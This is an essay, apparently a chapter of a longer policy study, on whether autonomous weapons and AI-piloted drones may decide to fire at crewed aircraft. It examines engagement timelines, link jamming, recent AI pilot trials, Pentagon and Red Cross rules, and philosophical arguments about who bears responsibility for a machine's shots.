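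Michael wants different degrees of autonomy for different degrees of risk, and he told the senators that Pentagon policy should account for these differences. A crewed aircraft would belong at a higher level of risk than anything in his scenarios. His examples support automatic fire at the missiles a jet releases, but people who insist that a human decide whether to fire on a crew can accept that too. To extend his examples to the jet itself, supporters need to show that it leaves defenders as little time to respond as its missiles do.

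### How long two fighters have

To estimate the time available, suppose two fighters fly straight at each other, each at 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound at high altitude. The distance between them shrinks by 600 metres every second.

| Illustrative case | Distance | Closing speed | Time until they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fighter detected early | 80 km | 600 m/s | 133 seconds |
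| Stealthy enemy fighter detected late | 20 km | 600 m/s | 33 seconds |
| Missile already in flight | 20 km | 1,000 m/s | 20 seconds |

In the first case the operator has more time than Michael's missile defenders, but can't use all of it. If both sides' missiles are effective from 40 km, the fighters reach that distance after 67 seconds. The side that fires first gains an advantage, because the other may have to turn away to survive. If the operator thinks for ten seconds, the enemy comes six kilometres closer.

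Even so, 67 seconds is enough for a trained person with a clear display to judge one aircraft. If one operator has to judge twelve, that leaves less than six seconds for each. Late detection shortens the time just as much. So the case for leaving the decision to a machine depends less on the speed of jets than on how many arrive at once and how far away the defenders detect them. The missile in the last row, which leaves the least time, has no crew.

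A person can also choose the target early and leave the timing of the shot to software. An operator could select a particular fighter at 80 km and let the software launch when the geometry is best. The Pentagon would class that weapon as semi-autonomous. This arrangement recovers most of the lost seconds in long-range combat, and a person still decides whether to attack that aircraft.

Leaving the decision to fire with the pilot works less well at close range, where an enemy may appear without warning and a chance to use the gun may last a second or two. JAPCC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article from a NATO-affiliated air power centre, raises the question of whether pilots should keep every decision to fire when their reaction time could make them miss the chance. Its author still found it hard to imagine software firing missiles without human authorisation while a pilot on board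 managed the battle, and thought AI was more likely to advise the pilot.

Supporters also argue that if one side's fighters wait for approval and the other side's don't, the side that waits may lose. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that speakers at an Air Force conference warned of fast and reckless enemy AI that may not operate under the same oversight. They were discussing defence against drones, and the two speakers quoted by name are technology chiefs at companies in the field. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under President Biden, has no such system to sell and makes a related case. His 2026 book *Lethal Autonomy* warns that the United States could be left behind, according to the Washington Examiner's *Unmanned tanks, planes, battleships, and more*. While still in office, he said that automation would be critical for managing hundreds of aircraft and their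 weapons against as many targets, but "still with human oversight", as quoted in Defense Daily's *Automation Critical In Managing Future Fight, Kendall Says*.

The competitive argument is hard to dismiss or test because air forces don't publish the settings they would use in combat. If it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a crew, an enemy's willingness to do it makes a force that refuses more likely to lose, but doesn't make the act right. Someone who regards the human decision as a safeguard, to keep as long as the risk of losing is acceptable, should give the argument much more weight.

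### When jamming cuts the link

A person can approve a shot by an uncrewed fighter only if a message gets through, and near enemy territory, jammers may block it. Trsek counts freedom from vulnerable control links among the main benefits of autonomy, which is a strong argument. If a drone can never fire without a fresh order, the enemy can jam it instead of shooting it down, and one jammer may stop several drones from firing.

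If the drone loses contact, its software could respond in at least three ways: break off and fly home, finish engaging the aircraft an operator had already selected, or continue selecting new targets that meet its commander's conditions. The Pentagon's original 2012 directive on these weapons took the second approach for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, requiring designs that would not select new targets after losing contact. Only the third response keeps the drone as dangerous to the enemy as it was before losing contact, and it is also the only one that requires people to accept that a machine may choose which crew to shoot down.

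A drone that breaks off may be lost, which is expensive but not always disastrous, because nobody is aboard. An Air Force colonel said in June 2026 that the service's new combat drones had met their goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A, which would be about $28 million each. The harder case is a drone protecting a crewed tanker or fighter, because holding fire then puts people at risk. But a crew may then be close enough to control the drone over a short directional link, which is harder to jam than a satellite link to another continent.

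Jamming also deprives a drone of evidence. Much of an air defence network's information about a track comes from other radars and from reports of where friendly aircraft are flying. A drone that has lost contact with its operator has often lost this information too, along with any news of a ceasefire. It would have to choose a target alone when it had the least information. An enemy capable of jamming the link may also be able to deceive the sensors, for example by recording the drone's radar pulses and sending them back with a delay, so that an aircraft seems to be where there is none. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that electronic warfare and false inputs can turn an opponent's reliance on autonomy into "a targetable vulnerability".

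ARI also argues that under real operating conditions, human supervision becomes rubber-stamping, because people trust automated systems too readily and have too little time. If so, a working link does not guarantee a considered decision, and supporters of machine decisions can fairly ask what is lost when the drone's link is jammed. The answer depends on whether the operator was choosing targets or only confirming the software's choices.

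### What AI pilots have done

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight trials. Programs from several companies fought one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual reality headset, in all five fights. The JAPCC article points out that the program received the pilot's position and movements directly as data, so it did not have to find or track its opponent, and that it ran on a rack of computers that would not then have fitted in a fighter. The trials were a good test of manoeuvring with perfect information, which no pilot has in combat.

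The work then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023 an AI flew it in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, with a pilot on board in case something went wrong, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Officials declined to say which aircraft won. Copp's *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024) reports that in May 2024 Kendall rode in an AI-controlled F-16 as it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its AI had practised evading missiles in the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* (2026).

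Centaur, an AI pilot from the German company Helsing, was tested in simulated long-range combat in May and June 2025. It made three flights over the Baltic in a Swedish Gripen E fighter, and by the third it was flying against a crewed Gripen D. TWZ reports that the testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs cut off command data from outside the aircraft. Losing that data resembles part of what jamming would do. Centaur flew the aircraft and signalled when to fire simulated missiles, but the pilot kept control of the trigger. According to Helsing (2025), a safety pilot could take back control of the aircraft at any time.

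Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning, improving through trial and reward as it fought copies of itself in simulation. Helsing says it can gain decades of virtual flying experience within 24 hours. Marcus Wandt, the Saab executive and test pilot who flew with it, said it was "not a given" that a human would beat an AI-supported opponent. Three flights by the companies that sell the aircraft and the software show that an AI pilot trained in simulation can handle a real fighter, which people had reason to doubt in 2020, but they can't establish how often it would win.

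The X-62A's most important test for this argument took place in April 2026. It completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin (2026), which supplied the software. In each intercept, the X-62A found the T-38 and manoeuvred against it, and nobody fired a weapon. The AI also locked on to the target by itself, which human operators had done in the earlier dogfights while the AI flew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

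The AI used a pod that detects heat, so it never had to switch on a radar. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that the sensor readings were live and noisy, whereas earlier tests had often fed the aircraft simulated ones. Using live readings removes one of the main reservations about AlphaDogfight. The figure of 27 includes only completed intercepts, so it doesn't show the success rate.

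*X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) describes a parallel programme in which engineers tested safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its users have set. Trsek's proposal would need a similar safeguard for weapons, one that could block a shot however good the tactical opportunity was. The Air Force is now fitting a new radar to the X-62A and plans more elaborate flights in early 2027.

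### Good at flying, untested at identifying

In each of these tests, the organisers had decided beforehand which aircraft was the enemy. The T-38 over California, for example, was there for the X-62A to intercept. The published accounts do not describe the AI having to judge whether an aircraft was hostile, or to distinguish it from an airliner and a friendly fighter with a broken transponder. An AI that beat every human pilot in such trials could still shoot down its own side's tanker, because identifying an enemy takes different skills from defeating one.

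Supporters can reply that identification is a separate program that other engineers are working on. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced a test called Project Overwatch, in which an AI model on an F-35 identified an aircraft or other contact and showed the result on the pilot's display. The company called this the first time a tactical AI model had produced an independent identification in flight. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the model resolved ambiguities among "emitters" (usually radars and radios) and noted that the company gave few details about the AI. The Jerusalem Post reported that the pilot remained responsible for the final decision.

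Overwatch is more relevant than any of the dogfights to whether a machine may decide to fire, but much less is public about it. The public information doesn't include how often the model labelled a friendly or civilian aircraft as hostile, or how often a pilot with the same readings did so.

That figure would be hard to establish even with full access. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) points to a shortage of good training data, because unfriendly countries hide what their aircraft can do. A model can learn from thousands of recordings of its own side's F-16s, but may have few of an enemy's newest fighter and perhaps none of the radar settings the enemy is saving for a war. Software can practise dogfighting millions of times in a simulator because engineers know how aircraft move, but they know far less about how an enemy will try to disguise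 itself.

This does not refute Trsek, who asked only that machines match or exceed human performance. Pilots face the same unfamiliar signals and remember fewer others to compare them with. But his argument depends on machines meeting that standard, and the tests so far have mostly shown that a machine can fly and fight, which he took for granted.

### Who decides when an uncrewed platform fires

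Uncrewed vessels have reportedly shot down crewed military aircraft. Ukraine's military intelligence service said that one of its Magura sea drones, a small uncrewed boat armed with missiles, destroyed a Russian Mi-8 helicopter near Crimea on December 31, 2024, and that others shot down two Su-30 fighters near the port of Novorossiysk in May 2025. Ukraine describes the boats as remotely controlled. On that account, an operator chose to fire each time, and heat-seeking guidance then steered the missile to the aircraft, much as it would after a launch from a fighter. These cases are therefore not a precedent for letting software choose the target.

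Armed drones have so far practised air-to-air attacks on uncrewed targets. An Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat hit a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120 missile in December 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). Turkey's Kizilelma has also shot down an aerial target.

The American drones, known as Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Anduril's YFQ-44A was the first to fire a missile, in a test over the Mojave Desert that the Air Force announced in July 2026. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the AIM-120 missile was inert and its target existed only as data. An Anduril executive told Breaking Defense that the company's software took in a target track, an operator then ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft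 fired. The other model, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, launched an AIM-120 from an internal bay in a test that became public on November 30. Its target was also digital, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants at least 500 drones of these two types by 2032.

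The U.S. Air Force says its Collaborative Combat Aircraft drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator, who keeps command of the aircraft at all times, may decide to release a weapon (*Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, 2026). This policy rules out letting a machine decide to shoot, at least for these aircraft and for now. But it depends on a working link between the operator and the drone, and the Air Force did not explain in the announcement what a drone should do if jamming cut that link.

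In the same announcement General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said that the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Whether this is consistent with the policy depends on what a parameter may be. With the same drone, missile and radio link, a pilot could choose the target by specifying one aircraft and the next two minutes, or could approve a category, such as any hostile fighter within 50 km, and leave the software to choose which crew to fire at.

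## The view that an elected government's authority keeps humans responsible

Supporters of the government-authority argument think humans remain responsible for the shot even if the pilot approves only a category of target, because a commander gave the pilot the right to choose that category and, in a democracy, voters chose the government they both serve. The argument requires only that people with the right to choose targets told the software what to fire at, not that the software judges aircraft better than people do.

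Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. By electing a government, citizens authorise it to use force in their defence.
2. The government authorises commanders to use force within the law and the rules of engagement.
3. Commanders limit what a weapon may fire at, where and for how long, and they or their subordinates activate it.
4. Each engagement within those limits is therefore a human act, and humans answer for it.

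So if the battery at the air base fires at the fast jet, the commander who set it to automatic has attacked the jet, acting on the authority of a defence minister and ultimately of the voters.

In June 2026, President Trump endorsed something close to the first three steps in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, a White House directive on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In its purpose section, he traces trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability, from our democratic process" through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission. He does not say that a machine's engagements are human acts. Under the heading of accountability, he makes commanders answer for free speech, surveillance and Americans' privacy, but does not mention mistaken engagements. He also defines the chain of command as a "succession of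 individuals", which excludes machines. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum keeps accountability for military AI inside that chain instead of giving it to outside regulators.

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, comes close to applying the argument to crewed aircraft. His example is a ship whose anti-aircraft weapon fires by itself at an attacking squadron of piloted aircraft. But his case rests on the commanders' decisions and on a supervisor who can stop the weapon, not on elections. The full argument, applied to a crew that no person has considered, is a reconstruction from several writers' work.

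### The responsibility gap

Critics mostly attack the claim that humans answer for each engagement. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagined an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asked whom they should charge when the AI made the decision.

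*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) sets out Sparrow's reasoning. The designers built the machine to learn and adapt, so they could not predict or control what it would do. The commander gave a lawful order and is in much the same position as an officer whose subordinate disobeys. Nobody can punish the machine unless it can suffer, and a machine complex enough to suffer might matter morally as much as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would bring no moral gain. Sparrow concluded that nobody is responsible, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong, because he thinks a just war requires someone to answer for the killing.

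Philosophers call this alleged situation a responsibility gap, a term from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. The same could happen over the air base if the software misidentified a friendly jet with a broken transponder as an enemy. A person who carelessly fired at the jet would be to blame, but if the software fired, the engineers could blame the commander, and the commander could blame the software.

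Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than it first seems to. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, quotes Sparrow conceding that using a weapon that is merely hard to predict is like firing long-range artillery, and that the commanding officer remains responsible. Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode follow conditions that people wrote, so on Sparrow's account they probably leave no responsibility gap. Sparrow was thinking of machines that act for reasons of their own. An AI pilot such as Centaur, which learned its tactics by fighting copies of itself, is somewhere in between.

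### What a commander controls

Himmelreich replies that commanders still have enough control over weapons that choose their own targets to be responsible for what those weapons do. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur with the order and would not occur without it. A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound therefore controls whether the compound is hit.

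If the commander instead sends the drone to patrol a region and attack any legitimate target, the commander does not control whether it bombs one particular target, because on a similar day the same order might lead it to another target or to none. The commander still controls whether the drone is in the region and able to bomb something. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and thinks that controlling it is enough to make the commander answerable for taking the risk.

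Himmelreich supports this with two cases. In the first, a killer starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer did not control which of them died, but is plainly responsible. In the second, the head of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger, and the climber and a ranger die. The head may have done nothing wrong but still has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich adds that commanders can hardly say they did not foresee a mistaken attack, since everyone knows soldiers and machines sometimes misidentify targets.

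This is a good answer to the charge that nobody is responsible, but it only partly supports the government-authority argument. The probabilistic outcome includes the possibility that the weapon hits nothing, so a commander who controls that outcome controls little more than whether to switch the weapon on. Himmelreich explicitly denies that the commander is responsible for the particular strike. So on his account, the officer at the air base is responsible for letting the battery shoot, but the shot at this jet isn't the officer's act in the way that pulling a trigger would be. He also leaves open when the officer deserves blame.

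His definition also has awkward results higher up the chain. A defence minister may meet it, if no battery could be in automatic mode without the minister's permission. A single voter does not, because the battery would almost certainly have been there however that person voted. Himmelreich also limits his claim to commanders with a real choice about deploying the weapon. A colonel under orders to use automatic mode may not have had that choice, in which case more of the responsibility belongs to whoever gave the order.

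### How much risk is fair

Simpson and Müller agree with Sparrow that responsibility gaps exist, but they deny that military robots create the one he describes. Sparrow compared robots to child soldiers, who understand too little to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller reply that when a child soldier kills someone, the adults who armed and led the child are responsible. In a well-governed state, they say, this responsibility extends to the political level. Their argument is the clearest support in the philosophical literature on the gap for tracing responsibility for a machine's shots to a government.

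But Simpson and Müller find a different gap, which they illustrate with a bridge. Engineers build it to withstand a certain load and flood, and officials inspect it. Someone is to blame if it collapses under a permitted load, but perhaps nobody is if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that people needed elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level.

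For weapons, this means governments must set and enforce the tolerance level, engineers must build to it, and commanders must keep the weapon within the conditions it was built for. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the resulting deaths. Even if everyone does, a weapon might still attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for that death. Whoever fields the weapon may still owe compensation, as a drug company may to a patient who suffers a known side effect.

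They set two conditions for accepting such deaths. The enemy's non-combatants must face less risk from a force with robots than from an all-human one, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. They compare this with a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if a burst is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

Simpson and Müller object to some policies that would reduce total deaths. They consider 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 are expected to die. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11, but does so by raising the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller object to this because it makes some people less safe for the benefit of others. They accept a policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, because nobody is worse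 off.

The same test could apply to friendly aircrews, although Simpson and Müller do not discuss them. A battery might shoot down fewer friendly aircraft overall than human operators do, but put one ally's helicopter crews in more danger than before because its engineers had few recordings of those helicopters.

Simpson and Müller list air-to-air combat among the settings where robots could most obviously meet their conditions, since non-combatants are rarely present or are easy to identify. They assume that combatants have no complaint against being killed, so the risk to an enemy pilot does not count. In their defence of these weapons, people remain responsible for the system but nobody is to blame for some wrongful deaths, which gives up part of what the government-authority argument seems to promise.

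### Responsibility that many people share

Miller notes that people in armed forces rarely kill alone. In his example, a soldier reports a man laying a bomb, analysts confirm it from a drone's video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They do different jobs but share an aim and depend on each other to achieve it, so Miller holds each of them responsible for the killing, jointly with the others. He also holds politicians and commanders responsible for unjust harm done by an autonomous weapon if they knew or should have known it might do that harm, along with designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information.

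In the ship case, so many crewed aircraft attack that no operator could handle each one. The commanders have decided beforehand what kinds of target the weapon may engage. After selecting an aircraft, the weapon waits briefly, then fires unless someone stops it. Miller sees no moral requirement here to judge each attacker separately. He acknowledges that the weapon might mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's even with no civilians nearby, and that the right choice may differ between battles. If the commanders use the weapon, they are jointly responsible for the result, good or bad.

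In a later journal article, Miller (2025) adds a harder case, in which civilians are close by and only the machine can stop a single attacker in time. He thinks someone ought to make an informed judgement about the target in this case, but has no time to do so. Deploying the weapon might still be justified if the attacker would otherwise kill a great many civilians.

Miller permits much less than the government-authority argument appears to. He rejects weapons that nobody can override, and prefers a weapon that waits for human approval whenever such a weapon can do the job. On this reasoning, a battery could fire by itself at thirty bombers but should wait for the operator if it faces a lone jet and there is enough time. An uncrewed fighter that chose its own targets after losing its link would be unacceptable, no matter who had authorised it. He also says that even weapons that wait for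 approval generally should not be used outside theatres of war, which would rule out automatic fire at a reconnaissance plane in peacetime.

When so many people share responsibility, it can be hard to say how much each person bears. Miller proposes assigning duties in advance. Armed forces could specify for each job what its holder must check and when that person must stop the weapon, so that an investigator would know whose failure to look for. He would also vary punishment according to each person's contribution, and usually punish commanders more heavily than their subordinates.

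### Moving the decision earlier

If there is no time to think during an attack, people could do the thinking beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" for weapons that will act too fast for them to follow, or so slowly that their attention will wander. She models these on the advance care directives that patients write in case they later become unable to decide, for example to refuse tube feeding.

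A commander would prepare such a directive by working with experts and running the system through many simulated situations, slowing down the fast ones to examine each decision. A directive for the air base might let the battery engage drones within 20 km at night, but a fighter only after two failed IFF interrogations and a radio warning. It might forbid the battery to engage anything in a published flight corridor, or any crewed aircraft once the battery loses contact with headquarters.

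Devitt holds commanders responsible only if they are free to refuse, know how the system is likely to behave, and can reason about probabilities and hypothetical cases. If superiors withhold information to get a commander's signature, the commander is not acting freely enough to be responsible. A directive could therefore show that responsibility lies with the superiors who misled the commander.

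Devitt also acknowledges that advance care directives have a mixed record in medicine. They have helped some groups, such as dementia patients, but there is much evidence that they have little connection with the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and patients struggle to imagine what they will face. Devitt expects similar problems in war, though she points out that engineers can restrict a machine to a small set of actions and that it will not reconsider the agreement.

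The analogy has another weakness. A patient's directive carries weight largely because it concerns the patient's own body, while a commander who signs a control directive is deciding what will happen to someone else. The analogy makes it plausible that a person can responsibly decide something in advance, but it can't show that the commander has the right to make this decision about a pilot.

Under human certification, officials decide even earlier, testing a weapon and declaring it fit for use before any commander receives it. Simpson and Müller want governments to license military robots the way they license drugs. A certificate can establish that a type of battery misidentifies aircraft rarely enough under stated conditions, but not that a battery has correctly identified the jet now on its radar, just as approval of a drug does not establish that a particular patient should take it. Still,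 the test results would show the commander how large a risk automatic mode involves, and both Himmelreich's and Devitt's arguments require the commander to know this.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase as Devitt for a broader kind of delegation. Many Western armed forces practise "mission command", in which a superior explains an operation's purpose and limits and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines, partly because an enemy can cut the communication links needed for constant supervision. They dismiss the responsibility gap, arguing that people make a series of decisions before any such weapon is deployed, so a "chain of responsibility is always present".

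Mission command relies on qualities that machines mostly lack. Hepworth and colleagues themselves say the principle of mutual trust does not apply to machines, and they think machines can follow a commander's intent only in some contexts. A lieutenant who departs from the plan can explain why and face a court martial if the reason was bad. If a machine with the same freedom departs from the plan, only the people above it can explain the decision or be tried for it.

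People who defend the argument disagree about whether the battery is a tool or more like a subordinate. If it is a tool, the chain of command ends with the officer who switched it on, and that officer is responsible for using it, as with any other weapon. But then nobody has judged whether this jet should be shot down, because tools do not judge. If the battery is more like a subordinate, one can say that it made a judgement within its orders, but the last member of the chain cannot bear responsibility, which is Asaro's objection to delegating the authority to kill. Miller's insistence that no machine can hold a soldier's role supports the view that the battery is a tool, as does the White House's definition of the chain of command. Hepworth and colleagues are closer to treating the machine as a subordinate.

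### Authority, responsibility and judgement

Authority, responsibility and judgement usually go together when a person fires, but the argument is easier to assess if one separates them. Authority is the right to decide. Responsibility means having to answer for the result, and perhaps taking the blame. Judgement here means that someone considered this particular target. The invented cases below show how one can be present without another.

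| Case | Did anyone have authority for the shot? | Does anyone answer for it? | Did anyone consider this aircraft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot identifies an enemy jet and fires under orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pilot knowingly fires during a ceasefire | No | Yes | Yes |
| An operator approves thirty tracks in a minute | Yes | Yes, with superiors | Barely |
| A battery in automatic mode fires at a jet within its limits | Yes, in advance | Yes, at least for the risk | No |
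| A faulty battery fires at a jet that its commander had excluded | No | Anyone who knew of the fault or should have | No |

Elections bear most directly on authority. They help explain why a colonel may order an attack but a private citizen who owned a missile could not. The pilot who breaks the ceasefire is responsible despite acting without authority, so responsibility can't simply come from the voters along with permission to shoot. Neither authority nor responsibility ensures that a person is watching the radar screen. Someone who agrees with Heyns that every death deserves deliberation could accept that the government authorised the battery and that the commander will answer for it, but still object that nobody thought about the people in the jet.

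### Whether authorising a rule is deciding a case

Supporters can reply, as Heller does, that a person can decide to kill without choosing the victim. Someone who sets a trap to kill whoever opens a door has decided to kill. Similarly, a commander who orders a battery to destroy enemy fighters intends the death of any crew that fails to eject. If the battery hits an enemy fighter, the commander can't deny responsibility for the result.

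The reply works less well when the battery hits the wrong aircraft. A commander who decides that the battery should destroy every hostile fighter has not yet decided whether a particular aircraft is one. Similarly, legislators who make speeding an offence do not convict any driver, because someone must still establish how fast each one was going. In automatic mode, software identifies the aircraft, and most of the possible mistakes are in that step. The commander has a serious responsibility for the rule and for trusting the software to apply it, but has not judged the individual case.

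The more a rule's author knows about the aircraft it will cover, the closer the rule comes to a decision. This is a problem for an argument based on elections, because elected leaders usually know the least about the particular case. A minister may approve rules of engagement months before the jet takes off, while the battery's unelected crew know far more about the jet.

### An argument that covers any weapon

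An elected government could authorise a battery to fire at everything in the sky bigger than a large bird. Voters would have chosen the government, which empowered the commander, who set the absurdly wide limits and switched the battery on. The argument applies equally to this battery and to one with careful limits. It also applies to landmines and to the nuclear-armed autonomous weapons that Miller calls unconscionable.

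A supporter can accept that humans are responsible for landmines, because the argument was only meant to establish who is responsible for a weapon. But on this reading, the argument cannot establish that anyone may use the weapon. An election doesn't provide the evidence needed to let batteries fire at crewed aircraft, which is that the batteries identify aircraft well enough, as Trsek argued, or that they spread the risk fairly, as Simpson and Müller require.

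### Governments that nobody elected

An unelected general who sets a battery to automatic is just as responsible for what it does as an elected government's general would be. If responsibility depended on elections, a dictator's autonomous weapons would leave a gap in responsibility that a president's would not, which is hard to believe. Simpson and Müller hold Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and forced them to fight, responsible for the killings those children committed, even though he had no lawful authority over anyone.

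An election may add a better right to use force and some hope that the people responsible will have to explain themselves. In the just-war tradition, a war needs proper authority as well as a just cause. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) explains that, on the usual interpretation, only a state that represents its citizens and has international recognition can rightly start a war. This excludes private individuals, failed states and evil dictatorships. Some philosophers would drop the authority requirement, since a just cause remains just even if the wrong people fight for it.

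Phillips considers a system that a state deploys in peacetime and that detects a threat and attacks before any official can respond. He asks, "Who went to war here?" One possible answer is that the state did, because it authorised the system to protect its interests, but Phillips doubts that this is enough. He draws on the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, who holds that the people in whose name a war is fought must be able to veto it, which they cannot do once a machine has started it.

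This objection has little force for the air base in wartime, because people decided to fight before anyone switched the battery on. It is much stronger for a border in peacetime, where an automatic battery that shoots down a neighbour's reconnaissance plane may start a war before any minister hears about it. The voters authorised their government to decide whether to risk a war, and they may reasonably complain if it left that decision to a standing order and a radar track.

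### The pilot who authorised nothing

Phillips reports that Benbaji's account of proper authority also includes obligations to the people harmed by a war, but does not discuss these obligations further. Those people could include the crew of the fast jet. The crew did not vote for the government that authorised the battery and cannot vote it out, so any right that government has to kill them cannot come from their consent to its rule.

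Supporters can answer that the pilot joined an air force and accepted the danger of being shot down. But that acceptance would justify a shot from a monarchy's battery as much as one from a democracy's. The argument is also weaker for a conscript, and it hardly applies to a crew on peacetime patrol, who have not entered a war.

A friendly crew has a stronger claim on the government that authorized the weapon than an enemy crew does. The friendly crew may have voted, and the same government deployed both them and the battery, so if the software mistakes them for an enemy, their families can demand an explanation from ministers who depend on public support. An enemy pilot's family can demand one too, but has no vote to back the demand. Any protection for the enemy crew has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the laws of war, which bind a government whether or not it was elected.

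## Whether a crew on board changes the rules for the target

In wartime, an enemy may generally attack a military aircraft whether or not anyone is in it. However, the laws of war protect aircraft that carry the wounded, and they forbid attacks on aircrew who surrender or bail out. Governments, the Red Cross and campaigners have also been drafting rules for autonomous weapons, and many of these depend on whether the target is an object or a person. The drafters have mostly treated a fighter with a pilot in it as an object.

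### The American wording of 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon's 2012 directive exempted some autonomous weapons from an extra review by senior officials. One exemption covered weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. A person had to supervise these weapons, which could select and engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets".

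That exception clearly ruled out a gun that fires at soldiers climbing the base's fence, but its effect on a jet is less clear. On one reading, software that matches a radar track to a fighter's speed and height selects an aircraft, and the pilot dies only because of being inside it. On another, a battery set to engage fighters selects people as well as aircraft, because whoever sets it knows that fighters have pilots. The first reading fits better with what the armed forces were already doing, because Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot could all fire automatically at aircraft, and the exemption described the kind of defence they provide.

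In 2023 the U.S. Department of Defense dropped the exception and limited the exemption to weapons that engage "materiel targets". The department's dictionary of military terms long gave aircraft as an example of materiel, along with ships and tanks. The drafters specified that the bases and vehicles these weapons may defend have people inside or on board, but they did not exclude targets with people on board. So a jet with a pilot fits the new wording better than the old.

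The other conditions limit automatic fire at crewed jets more than the word "materiel" does. The battery at the air base qualifies if someone is supervising it and the jet is part of a mass raid or arrives with very little warning. A lone jet that the radar detects 80 km away might not qualify, because at 300 metres per second it would take more than four minutes to reach the base. An uncrewed fighter on a mission to hunt enemy jets does not qualify, because it isn't defending a base or a ship.

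In 2023 the department also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend its own remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. This exemption applies even without a mass attack or a shortage of time. The department could therefore develop, without the extra review, a supervised weapon that could kill a pilot to save a vehicle with nobody in it. Weapons outside the exemptions are still allowed if senior officials approve them.

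### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, made an influential proposal for new rules. The proposal would ban using autonomous weapons to target people (ICRC, 2022). It would allow some other autonomous weapons, but limit their targets and how long, how widely and how often they may strike.

A crewed fighter falls in the second group. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC proposes allowing autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", and it lists fighter jets, tanks and warships as examples.

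The ICRC considers each strike by an autonomous weapon a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. Commanders must therefore judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. They can do this for a fighter, which remains a military object throughout, but not for a bus that is carrying troops today and may carry civilians tomorrow.

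The fighter's crew are harder to judge in advance. The ICRC opposes weapons that target people partly because a combatant can become a protected person within seconds, by surrendering or collapsing from a wound, and a weapon that works from a general description of its targets may not detect the change. A pilot can also surrender or lose consciousness, and the law may then protect the pilot even though the aircraft is still a military object. Under the ICRC's standard, commanders must account for any reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike, so a commander would have to allow for this before activating the battery.

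The ICRC has acknowledged that weapons aimed at objects raise some of the same ethical concerns as weapons aimed at people. A note to its 2021 position (ICRC, 2021) quotes a report it wrote with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The two organisations thought ethical concerns were strongest when a weapon targets people, but added that these concerns "could also be raised in relation to inhabited military targets, such as military aircraft". The note also quotes a 2018 ICRC report, which suggested that the risk to human life might justify limits even on weapons that attack objects.

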